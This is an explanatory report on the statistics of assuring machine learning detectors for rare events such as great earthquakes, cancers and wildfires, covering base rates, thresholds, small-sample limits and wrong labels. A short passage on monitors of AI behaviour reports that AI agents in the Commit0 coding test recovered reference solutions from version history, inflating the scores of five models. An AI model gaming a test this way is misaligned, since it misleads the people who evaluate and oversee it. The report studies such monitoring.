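# Assuring machine learning detectors for rare catastrophic events with scarce ground truth

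## Detectors, rare events and the meaning of adequate

A machine learning detector is a trained model that scores each case it receives and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks run such detectors on card payments, hospitals on mammograms and blood samples, fire agencies on images from cameras and satellites, and AI developers on the behaviour of their own systems. In all these settings the target event, which the detector is meant to catch, is rare, and missing one can do serious harm. Somebody therefore has to argue that the detector is good enough to rely on. This work, called assurance, usually has to be done without the long record of past events that would make the argument easy.

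Earthquake warning in the Pacific Northwest is an especially hard case. The Cascadia Subduction Zone, a fault off the coast between northern California and British Columbia, last produced an earthquake of about magnitude 9 in 1700, and seismic instruments have recorded few moderate or large ones there. ShakeAlert, the public warning system that the US Geological Survey runs for California, Oregon and Washington, must still work in the next great earthquake. To make up for the missing recordings, Nye, Sahakian and colleagues simulated 112 ruptures in *Validation framework for semi-stochastic simulations in Cascadia earthquake early warning* (2026). Methods based on seismometers tend to underestimate the largest earthquakes, so ShakeAlert now also uses data from satellite positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved. Because these data are very noisy, Dybing, Melgar and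 colleagues, in *Detecting earthquakes in noisy real-time GNSS data with deep learning* (2026), trained a model to tell which stations show a real earthquake signal, and proposed using it to filter the data that enter ShakeAlert's magnitude estimate. Real recordings were so scarce that the team trained the model on more than 700,000 synthetic waveforms mixed with real station noise, and kept the real recordings for testing. Their case study was the Ridgecrest sequence in California, whose largest shock, in 2019, had a magnitude of 7.1. The model did better than a simple signal-to-noise filter.

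Nobody has observed how this model performs in a real magnitude 9 earthquake in Cascadia, and nobody can arrange one. What would we have to show, and from what evidence, before we could reasonably rely on such a detector?

### The basic measures

Suppose for now that ground truth, meaning what really happened, is known for each of ten million cases, 100 of which are target events. A detector flags 99 of the target events and one in every thousand harmless cases.

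| | Target event | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 10,000 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,989,900 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are target events, here 1 in 100,000. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of target events that the detector flags, here 99%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 1%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 0.1%. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false alarm rate, or 99.9%. Precision is the share of alarms that are target events, which in the table is 99 out of 10,099, or slightly under 1%.

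These definitions apply across fields. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that watch other AI systems for misbehaviour, uses the same miss rate and false alarm rate. According to the paper, the miss rate should be low for safety, and the false alarm rate should be low so that needless interventions do not overwhelm the people who oversee the system. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table, so neither depends on how common the target event is. Precision combines the columns, so it depends heavily on how common the event is.

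A detector's performance figures depend on what its evaluators choose to count as one case. A detector that scores a sensor feed once a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 86 false alarms a day. Most doctors would consider the same rate excellent for a test that each patient takes once a year.

### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule gives the precision of any detector from the other quantities. With base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f,

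precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

For the detector above, this is 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999), or 0.98%, so about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Odds are often easier to work with. Before the alarm, the odds of a target event are 1 to 99,999. The alarm multiplies them by r / f, here 990, to give about 1 to 101. The alarm is strong evidence, but the event is still improbable because the starting odds were so long.

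People make this mistake fairly often. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) uses nearly the same figures in an example about searching for extraterrestrial signals, with 10 artificial signals in a million and an algorithm that errs 0.1% of the time. An astronomer who reads the 0.1% as the chance that a given detection is wrong will announce a discovery with 99.9% confidence, when the correct figure is about 1%.

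The formula also shows that raising precision depends mainly on lowering the false alarm rate. Raising recall from 99% to 100% leaves precision at about 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold raises it to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, 1 in 100,000. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. If recall drops to 70%, the share falls only to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the site gets 100 false alarms a day against two real ones at most, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will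 care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations and steel mills suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, does not show any of this. The detector in the table is right 99.90% of the time, while one that never fires is right 99.999% of the time but catches nothing. Switching a detector off improves its accuracy whenever its precision is below one half, which can also happen when the event is less rare. NHS-Galleri, a trial with about 142,000 participants in England, offered half of them a yearly blood test in which a machine learning classifier scores chemical marks on free-floating DNA for signs of cancer. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (2026) reports that in the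 third year 561 of 62,323 people tested positive, of whom 257 had cancer. Another 704 people had cancer but tested negative. The test therefore made 1,008 errors (304 false alarms and 704 misses), whereas a test that always came back negative would have made 961.

The same distortion affects how reassuring negative results are. In that third round, 98.9% of the people who tested negative had no cancer, only slightly more than the 98.5% of everyone tested who had none.

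Recall depends on which target events the detector is applied to. An earlier validation study of the same blood test, summarised in the review *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*, compared people with and without cancer and found a recall of 51.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. In the NHS trial the false alarm rate stayed at 0.4% to 0.5%, but recall ranged from 27% to 37%. The validation results suggest one likely reason. The test caught 17% of stage I cancers and 90% of stage IV cancers, so a sample with more advanced disease will yield a higher recall at the same threshold. A statement of recall therefore needs an operating scope, meaning the conditions under which it is meant to hold.

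### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false alarm rate together, so somebody has to choose, and the standard way to choose is by cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a target event. Let C_false be how much worse an alarm is than silence when the case is harmless, and C_miss how much worse silence is than an alarm when the case is a target event. The expected cost of an alarm is then (1 − p) × C_false and that of silence is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

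p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule in this general form and notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm once the probability of the event reaches 0.1%. Such an alarm will very probably be false, so low precision is not in itself a defect.

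Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 in goodwill if it was legitimate. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment was fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it was legitimate. With these figures, the rule implies that the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, a $100 payment only if it exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment only if it exceeds about 4%.

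The rule requires a probability, and a detector's raw score is often something else. Developers commonly train on data in which target events are far more frequent than in the world, because a model learns little from one example in 100,000. Elkan gives the correction for a changed base rate, assuming that target events and harmless cases each look the same in both settings. The correction is large for rare events. If a model trained on half events and half harmless cases gives a score of 0.9, the odds of an event are 9 to 1 in the training data, but at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 the probability is only about 1 in 11,000. This case would pass a threshold of 0.1% applied to the raw scores, even though its probability is well below 0.1%.

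A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows C_miss for catastrophic events to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred. The threshold falls towards zero as C_miss grows. Once a miss is more than 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a base rate of 1 in 100,000 is already above the threshold, and the rule calls for an alarm on any case about which the detector has no information. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best classifier depends on costs and base rates only through a single ratio, the base rate times the cost of a miss, divided by the product of the share of harmless cases and the cost of a false alarm. Uncertainties about the base rate and the cost of a miss therefore multiply. If the base rate is unknown within a factor of ten and the cost of a miss within a factor of a hundred, the ratio used to set the threshold spans a factor of a thousand.

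The harm done by a false alarm also varies. Axelsson's operators stop responding, so the hundredth false alarm of the day lowers the value of every later true alarm in a way that the first did not. In practice, many organisations limit alarms to the number their staff can investigate, and look for the highest recall within that limit. This is workable, but it means accepting whatever miss rate results.

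Earthquake warning is a high-stakes example of this choice. *A population-based performance evaluation of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system* (Thompson, Hartog and Wirth, 2024) tested the system on 30 simulated magnitude 9 earthquakes in Cascadia. ShakeAlert sends alerts to the area where it expects shaking above a chosen intensity, and the study counted a person as warned in time if the alert arrived before shaking of that intensity. Most people in the region could be warned in time with the threshold set at weak shaking, but on average just under 60% could with it set at moderate shaking. The study also examined alerting the entire region as soon as ShakeAlert detects an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more along the coast. This might eliminate late and missed alerts except close to the epicentre, but millions of people would occasionally get a needless alert, most likely when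 the system overestimated a magnitude 7 earthquake on the small Gorda plate at the southern end of the zone. Most people would probably accept this, and they can decide without putting a figure on C_miss because such false alarms would be so rare.

### Three meanings of adequate

People who call a detector adequate may mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one meaning can be worthless for another.

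Calling a detector adequate may mean that it meets an absolute target, such as recall of at least 95% with no more than ten false alarms a day. Given enough data, anyone can check the detector against such a target, and the target stays the same even if competing detectors do badly. Axelsson's arithmetic implies a target for intrusion detection, a false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine learning systems had rates around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000, all far above that target. False alarm rates are easy to measure because harmless cases are plentiful. A recall target is much harder to verify, since a detector that catches ten events out of ten could still have a true recall of 75%.

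Or they may mean that the detector is no worse than what it replaces. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided which images needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. The investigators compared the rates of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. They had agreed in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. On this evidence, a health service can switch without much risk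 of doing worse. But the comparison doesn't show whether the old practice was good enough, and it can't be made where there is no old practice, as is the case for most cancers. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the established single-cancer programmes account for fewer than 7% of cancer diagnoses in England.

The most important sense of "adequate" is that using the detector reduces harm, counting everything people do in response to its alarms. The NHS-Galleri trial was designed to test something close to this. The detector worked in the narrow sense, but the trial missed its main outcome. *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (The ASCO Post, 2026) reports that screening found 1,173 cancers in the group that had the blood test and 290 in the group that did not. However, *First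 papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the two groups did not differ in the number of late-stage cancers (stages III and IV together). Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 14% among 12 cancers the investigators had specified beforehand, which is encouraging but was not the trial's main outcome.

Even late-stage diagnosis is a proxy for death from cancer, which is what patients care about, and the trial has not yet reported survival data. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* quotes a researcher who doubts that a drop in late-stage cancers can predict a drop in deaths when a single test covers many kinds of tumour. GRAIL, which makes Galleri, stands by the endpoint and points out that the analysis draws on screening for single cancers. Alarms also affect people who never took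 the test. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reported on a 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which the trial's follow-up examinations were associated with modest delays in other cancer diagnoses.

Whether ShakeAlert is adequate depends on the standard used. Timely warning for just under 60% of people would fail most absolute targets. It is clearly an improvement on the situation before October 2019, when public alerts began. Whether it would reduce harm depends on what people do with a few seconds of notice, which simulations of ground motion cannot show.

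### What stands in the way

All of these claims are hard to establish for three reasons. Target events are few. The reference labels, which are the recorded verdicts used in place of ground truth to score a detector, are poor or missing. And nobody can field-test the detector on the worst case.

The severity of each obstacle varies by field. Wildfires are common enough to count, but records of when and where they started are often rough, and no one may start a wind-driven firestorm to test a camera. Earthquakes are well labelled and small ones are abundant, but great ones are scarce. *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026) describes how ShakeAlert's testers replay recordings of moderate to large earthquakes, and a few synthetic ones, through each proposed change to the software. Card fraud occurs by the thousand, but labels may arrive weeks later, when a customer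 complains, and may never arrive for payments that the bank refused. Medical screening can be properly field-tested in a randomised trial, although a cancer that the test missed is recorded only when symptoms or a later examination reveal it.

Monitors of AI behaviour face all three obstacles: confirmed serious incidents are few, reviewers can disagree about whether an action was misbehaviour, and developers cannot let a catastrophe happen to test the monitor. Monitors must also detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding odd behaviour without fixed categories, argues that monitors built on rules or preset judgements may be unreliable for novel misbehaviour. The tool's developers used it to discover that AI agents in a programming test called Commit0 could recover the reference solution from the project's version history, which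 had inflated the scores of five models. Recall measured on known ways of cheating would not have shown whether a monitor could detect this one.

Anyone who wants to justify relying on a detector despite these obstacles can write an assurance case, which is an argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have written one for a satellite-based wildfire detector.

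## How much a small number of events can prove

Anyone writing an assurance case for a detector must base a claim about recall on a short list of past events. Suppose a wildfire detector has caught all 20 fires it has faced. Its measured recall is 100%, but a detector that misses one fire in ten would also catch all 20 about one time in eight. The record is good evidence, but it is hard to say how high a recall it supports.

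### From a clean record to a limit on the miss rate

Let p be the true miss rate. If every fire carries the same chance of a miss, and the outcome of one fire has no bearing on the next, the detector catches all n fires with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the miss rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. By convention, statisticians rule out any miss rate under which the record would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest miss rate that remains solves

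(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 20 fires the rule gives 15%, and the exact equation gives 13.9%. The fire agency can therefore claim a recall of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. This confidence is a property of the method, and means that a detector whose recall is below 86% would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

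Solving the equation for the number of events gives how many are needed to support a claim. The last column gives the time needed to observe that many in a region where the event occurs once in ten years.

| Recall claimed | Events needed, none missed | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 590 years |
| 99% | 299 | 2,990 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 29,950 years |

After 30 years in which the detector caught all three events, the region could claim only that its recall is at least 37%. Cascadia has no recorded magnitude 9 earthquakes, so for those the equation cannot rule out any recall, however low.

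Each miss increases the number of events needed to support the claim. With k misses, the exact limit is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a 5% chance. Claiming 95% recall requires 93 events if the detector misses one and 124 if it misses two. The testers must also fix the plan in advance. If they plan to stop at 59 events but continue to 93 after seeing one miss, a detector with a true recall of 95% has two chances to pass and will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

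### Four premises

The calculation depends on four assumptions that are all doubtful for rare catastrophes: that future events resemble the test events, that the outcomes are independent, that the labels are correct, and that the detector stays the same.

Future cases may stop resembling the test cases when the climate shifts, when a camera network expands into new terrain, or when an AI system misbehaves in a way that no test contained. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose estimating the share of future cases that will fall outside the operating scope and assuming that the detector fails on every one. If that share is q and the tests give an upper limit u on the miss rate inside the scope, the overall miss rate is at most u × (1 − q) + q. Their example is a component that recognises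 stop signs on German roads and may miss at most 0.2% of them. To show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images, the component must miss fewer than 149. If the car spends 0.05% of its time outside the scope, perhaps because it has crossed into France, the tests must show a miss rate of at most about 0.15% inside the scope.

This correction increases the number of events needed, which is a problem when events are scarce. If 2% of future fires will be of an untested kind, supporting a claim of 95% recall takes 97 events instead of 59. If 5% will be, no number of tests is enough. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that q is largely a matter of expert judgement.

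Developers often retrain learned detectors, and each retraining produces a different detector. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw the same problem in repairs to ordinary software. A bad fix can make the software worse by any amount, and only a long failure-free run afterwards can show that it did not. Lowering the alarm threshold without changing the model does not reduce recall, because every event that raised an alarm before will still raise one. The earlier limit on the miss rate therefore still holds.

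Developers commit a subtler breach when they use the test events to choose among versions of a detector. A version with 95% recall has slightly under a 5% chance of catching all 59 of 59 events. If a team tries 20 such versions and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. Versions of one model tend to miss the same events, which lowers that chance, but the published limit would still be too optimistic.

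Even one wrong label can substantially increase the number of events needed to prove a claim. If the record lists one of 59 fires as caught when the detector missed it, the fire agency needs 93 events to prove what it thought it had proved with 59.

### Events that come in clusters

The independence of events deserves more attention than it usually gets, because disasters tend to occur in clusters. One dry windstorm may start ten fires under the same smoke and light, and a detector that cannot detect fires through that smoke may miss all ten.

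A standard correction from survey statistics replaces the number of events n by an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of events in each cluster and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two events in the same cluster. Take 60 fires, all caught, in six outbreaks of ten. If the outcomes are independent, the guaranteed recall is 95%. If r is 0.5, the 60 fires count as 60/5.5, or about 11, and the guarantee falls to about 76%. If the outcomes within an outbreak always agree, there are only six pieces of evidence and the guarantee is 61%. (The correction is approximate here, since it was designed for averages and not for exact limits, but the size of the effect is right.) To recover the 95% claim at a correlation of 0.5, the agency would need about 325 fires in 33 outbreaks.

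A record with no misses contains no information about the correlation r, because it can't show whether misses tend to come in groups. An estimate of r has to come from other data, such as the detector's results on smaller fires or those of an earlier version that missed some fires.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed how much a slight doubt about independence can weaken the evidence from testing. Their example was a target used in assessing a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which allowed no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, 99% confidence that a system meets this target requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. They then allowed for the possibility that one failure makes another more likely on the next demand.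 In the extreme case, every demand has the same outcome as the first, so a system that just misses the target has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

Salako and Zhao imagined three assessors who were 60%, 63% and 83% confident in the system before testing, and who each gave a 5% probability to its successes being clustered rather than independent. Under the least favourable reading of those beliefs, the assessors' confidence rose with each success at first, but eventually fell towards zero. It fell because an extremely long run without failure is somewhat improbable even for a reliable system that fails independently, but unsurprising for an unreliable one whose successes cluster. Few wildfire detectors will face enough fires for this decline to begin. In practice, testing a detector on 20 fires from 20 different weeks and landscapes gives far more evidence than testing it on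 20 from the same August.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

The arithmetic of clean records has been familiar to software engineers for decades, because regulators ask for aircraft systems with fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. With a particular mathematical representation of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

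t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand failure-free hours support even odds of a thousand more. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require having already observed a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Similarly, if every value of recall seemed equally likely beforehand, a detector that has caught ten out of ten fires has a 52% chance of catching all of the next ten.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion from the binomial model. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The paper gives one exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If a computer can test each of those inputs in a tenth of a second, the expected test time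 falls to 1.32 years.

A shortage of recorded events limits the testing of rare-event detectors, even though a computer can run 3,000 recorded fires through a model in an afternoon. A target expressed per hour also implies a severe target for recall. If an event occurs once in ten years and the limit is one missed event in a billion hours, the detector may miss only about 1 event in 11,400, and proving that takes some 34,000 events.

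Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches, which for years reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They argue that operators could know this only after long use of many copies.

### Adding what engineers already know

The usual reply is that engineers already know how they built the detector, how it performed in the laboratory and how similar detectors have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test record. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability for each possible miss rate, and updates it after each event.

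Few assessors can honestly state a whole probability curve, though. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one or two facts about the curve. The method then finds which of the curves that fit those facts gives the least support to the claim.

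Suppose that an assessor has studied the design and laboratory results of the wildfire detector and is 80% confident that its miss rate is 1% or less. The assessor needs to support the weaker claim that the miss rate is 5% or less. Of the many priors consistent with the assessor's confidence, the least favourable to this claim puts 80% of the probability at a miss rate of exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 5%. A miss rate of 1% is the worst that the stated belief allows for a good detector, and a bad detector is hardest to expose when its miss rate is just above 5%.

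Now the detector catches 20 fires out of 20. A detector with a 1% miss rate does this with probability 0.99^20, or 0.818, and one with a 5% miss rate with probability 0.95^20, or 0.358. The confidence that the miss rate is within 5% becomes

(0.8 × 0.818) / (0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.358) = 0.90.

Each further fire the detector catches multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and confidence reaches 95% at the 38th fire. With the prior, the agency therefore needs 21 fewer fires than the 59 required by the classical calculation, a difference of 210 years if such fires occur once every ten years.

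A single miss greatly reduces confidence under this method. Suppose the detector misses the 39th fire. If the assessor has left open the possibility that a good detector never misses, the least favourable prior can assign every good detector a miss rate of zero. Under that prior, the miss proves that this detector is bad, and confidence drops permanently to zero. To avoid this, the assessor must commit to a floor, such as the belief that no detector of this kind has a miss rate below 0.1%. With that floor, confidence falls from 95% to 35% and recovers after another 71 fires without a miss. This brings the total to 110 fires, compared with 93 under the classical method.

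*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a safety monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. It examines the effect of a log that records the monitor's errors but not whether each was a miss or a false alarm. The missing detail makes no difference while the record is clean, but it matters a great deal after one error. In one scenario, an assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, a thousand times as many as an assessor who only counts errors. Ignoring the type, which had seemed a cautious simplification, therefore made the assessment optimistic.

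### How much of the work the prior does

The obvious objection is that the conclusion was mostly there at the start. In the wildfire example, the number of fires needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on the opening figure:

| Initial confidence in a miss rate of 1% or less | Fires needed, none missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 95% | 0 |

If an assessor's prior confidence rises from 80% to 90%, the agency needs 19 fewer fires as evidence, even though only the assessor's opinion has changed. The assessor must also be confident of a lower miss rate than the one claimed. If the assessor is 80% confident only that the miss rate is within 5%, the least favourable prior places good and bad detectors just on either side of 5%, where they perform alike, and no number of detected fires will raise that confidence above 80%.

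Strong prior confidence in a detector would most naturally come from the track record of the method used to develop it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes justify 80%, eight justify 90% and eighteen justify 95%. Here, a success is a detector whose miss rate is known to be 1% or less, and showing that takes 299 events for each detector. The method can therefore build up such a record only if the earlier detectors were built for more common events, and then somebody must argue that the new problem is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of similarity for software, and doubted that strong prior beliefs could usually be justified.

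The word "conservative" can also mislead. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad stress that the caution is relative. The least favourable prior changes with the observations, the statistical model and the claim. The guarantee covers only the parts of the prior that the assessor left unspecified, so the calculation takes the 80% as given.

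I think conservative Bayesian inference still has some use, if only because the alternative in practice is an assessor who combines the same information by intuition. With the formal method, a critic can see which number to dispute and how much the result would change if it were lower. But the objection is right that with 20 events, an argument for 99% recall rests almost entirely on the prior.

The method is perhaps most useful for carrying evidence from one setting to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has run safely through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. In its numerical example, adverse situations make up 14% of driving situations in winter and 9% in summer, and on this basis an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200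 clean summer situations, the guaranteed confidence in the safety claim is 84% if the winter record is ignored, and about 90% if a winter record of 1,000 clean situations is included. The 1,000 winter situations therefore add about as much confidence as 120 more summer ones would. More winter driving adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter resembles summer.

### How often each kind of input occurs

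So far we have assumed that every event is equally likely to be missed, but a learned detector misses some kinds of event more often than others. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) account for this when assessing a classifier in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate, for each cell, the probability that the next input falls there and the classifier's error rate within it. They then multiply the two and add up the results to get a weighted error rate. In a demonstration on artificial data with 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error rate was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49% because inputs were most frequent in the region where the classifier made its mistakes. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater inspection robot and to a wheeled robot that recognises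 traffic signs.

The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the dataset reflects real use. Dong and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that it may not, since developers often collect equal numbers of each class for training. Most cells contain no data, so the method treats the classifier's own most common answer in each of those cells as the truth. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell is therefore scored as making no errors there.

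When the target event is rare, total error rate and accuracy are the wrong measures because misses barely change them. To estimate recall, an assessor needs to know what share of fires, rather than of all cases, occurs under each condition. Suppose a detector catches 99% of daytime fires and 80% of night fires. Its recall will be 97% if 10% of future fires start at night and 91% if 40% do, and a record of 20 past fires can hardly establish which share to expect.

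### Why false alarms are easier to measure

The same equations apply to false alarms, with harmless cases in place of target events, and harmless cases are easier to collect. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless cases without an alarm, which a camera that scores one image a minute collects in seven months. Neighbouring images are far from independent, since one bank of fog can affect thousands of them, but testers can compensate by running more cameras for longer.

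The detector from the start of the report raised 10,000 false alarms in ten million cases, which puts its false alarm rate between 0.098% and 0.102% if the cases are independent. But it was tested on only 100 target events and missed one, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4.7%, nearly five times the measured rate.

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because somebody normally investigates an alarm and a miss doesn't raise one. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, people would have to check about 5.9 million randomly chosen cases to find 59 target events.

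## Labels that are wrong

The calculations so far assume that evaluators know which cases were target events. But they have only a reference label, such as a fire report, an earthquake catalogue or a doctor's diagnosis, which can differ from ground truth. Labellers make random slips, such as entering a fire under the wrong date, and these usually make a detector look worse than it is. Labellers may also disagree about what counts as an event, which can make the detector look better or worse. The labels and the detector may also share errors, which make the detector look better than it is, as when haze hides a fire from both the camera and the lookout who writes the reports.

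### How a perfect detector gets a recall of 47%

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 cases are target events. The labels correctly mark 90 of them as events, but also mark 0.01% of the harmless cases, or about 100. The labels are correct for about 99.99% of all cases, yet only 90 of the 190 cases marked as events are target events. Three detectors scored against these labels would perform as follows.

| Detector | Scored recall | Scored precision | True recall | True precision |
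|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 47% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Catches every event, but also flags half of the wrongly marked cases | 74% | 93% | 100% | 67% |
| Copies every label | 100% | 100% | 90% | 47% |

The ranking is upside down. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formula. Let b be the base rate, r and f the detector's true recall and false alarm rate, and s and g the recall and false alarm rate of the labels. If the detector and the labels err independently,

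scored recall = (b × r × s + (1 − b) × f × g) / (b × s + (1 − b) × g).

When the detector has few false alarms, its measured recall is close to its true recall multiplied by the precision of the labels. A detector that catches 80% of events would score 38% in the example. Labels for rare events therefore have the same base rate problem as detectors. For the perfect detector to score 95%, only about 1 harmless case in 210,000 could be mislabeled as an event.

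Labels that miss events at random do less damage. If they missed half of the events but never marked a harmless case as an event, the measured recall would still be right on average, because the labelled events would be a fair sample of all events.

### Errors that the detector shares with its labels

A detector can realistically copy its labels' mistakes, because developers train detectors to reproduce labels. If the training and test labels come from the same process, the detector can learn the mistakes that process tends to make, and the test will count them as correct. Subtil and colleagues account for these shared errors by adding a term to the formula that depends on how strongly the detector and the labels agree among cases with the same true state. For the second detector in the table, this term adds 26 percentage points to the scored recall.

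Misses shared by the labels and the detector are more dangerous than shared false alarms. Suppose the labels omit the 40 smallest of 100 fires and the detector misses the same 40. Its measured recall would be 100%, although its true recall is 60%.

Hospital records may produce such misses for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. A surveillance definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) requires a blood culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected may receive no antibiotics and therefore no label. A model that uses medication records may also give this patient a low score.

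Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied a widely used model of this kind on 198,494 hospital visits. To check whether the model was only picking up doctors' suspicions, they discarded the scores it gave after doctors had begun to act. Under the CDC definition, discarding scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not hurt its performance. Under another definition, Sepsis-3, the chance that the model ranked a random sepsis case above a random non-sepsis case fell from 89% to 75% when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. Neither check can reveal patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, because those patients have no sepsis label.

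### Checking the labels again

Evaluators often start by inspecting the detector's apparent mistakes. In *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning*, Meier, Ross and colleagues (2019) trained several classifiers to tell local earthquakes from other sudden signals. One neural network missed 504 of about 75,000 test recordings labelled as earthquakes, or 0.67%. The team inspected these 504 recordings and found that a "significant fraction" were mislabelled and that the network had classified them correctly. If half of the 504 were label errors, the true miss rate would be about 0.34%.

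Checking only the detector's apparent mistakes can't lower its score, because it misses cases where the label and the detector are both wrong. Meier and colleagues built their noise set from sensor triggers, removing any within two minutes of a catalogued earthquake, and acknowledged that uncatalogued earthquakes might remain. If the network also classified one of these as noise, the test would count the miss as a success.

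Medical statisticians call a similar procedure discrepant analysis, in which a further test settles only the cases where the new test and the reference disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration considers it an inappropriate way to estimate accuracy. The copying detector would keep its perfect score under this procedure because it never disagrees with its labels. But Subtil and colleagues found discrepant analysis the least biased of four simple methods in most of their scenarios with independent errors. In their main example, a test with a true recall of 90% would have an estimated recall of 56% against one poor reference test and 94% after discrepant analysis.

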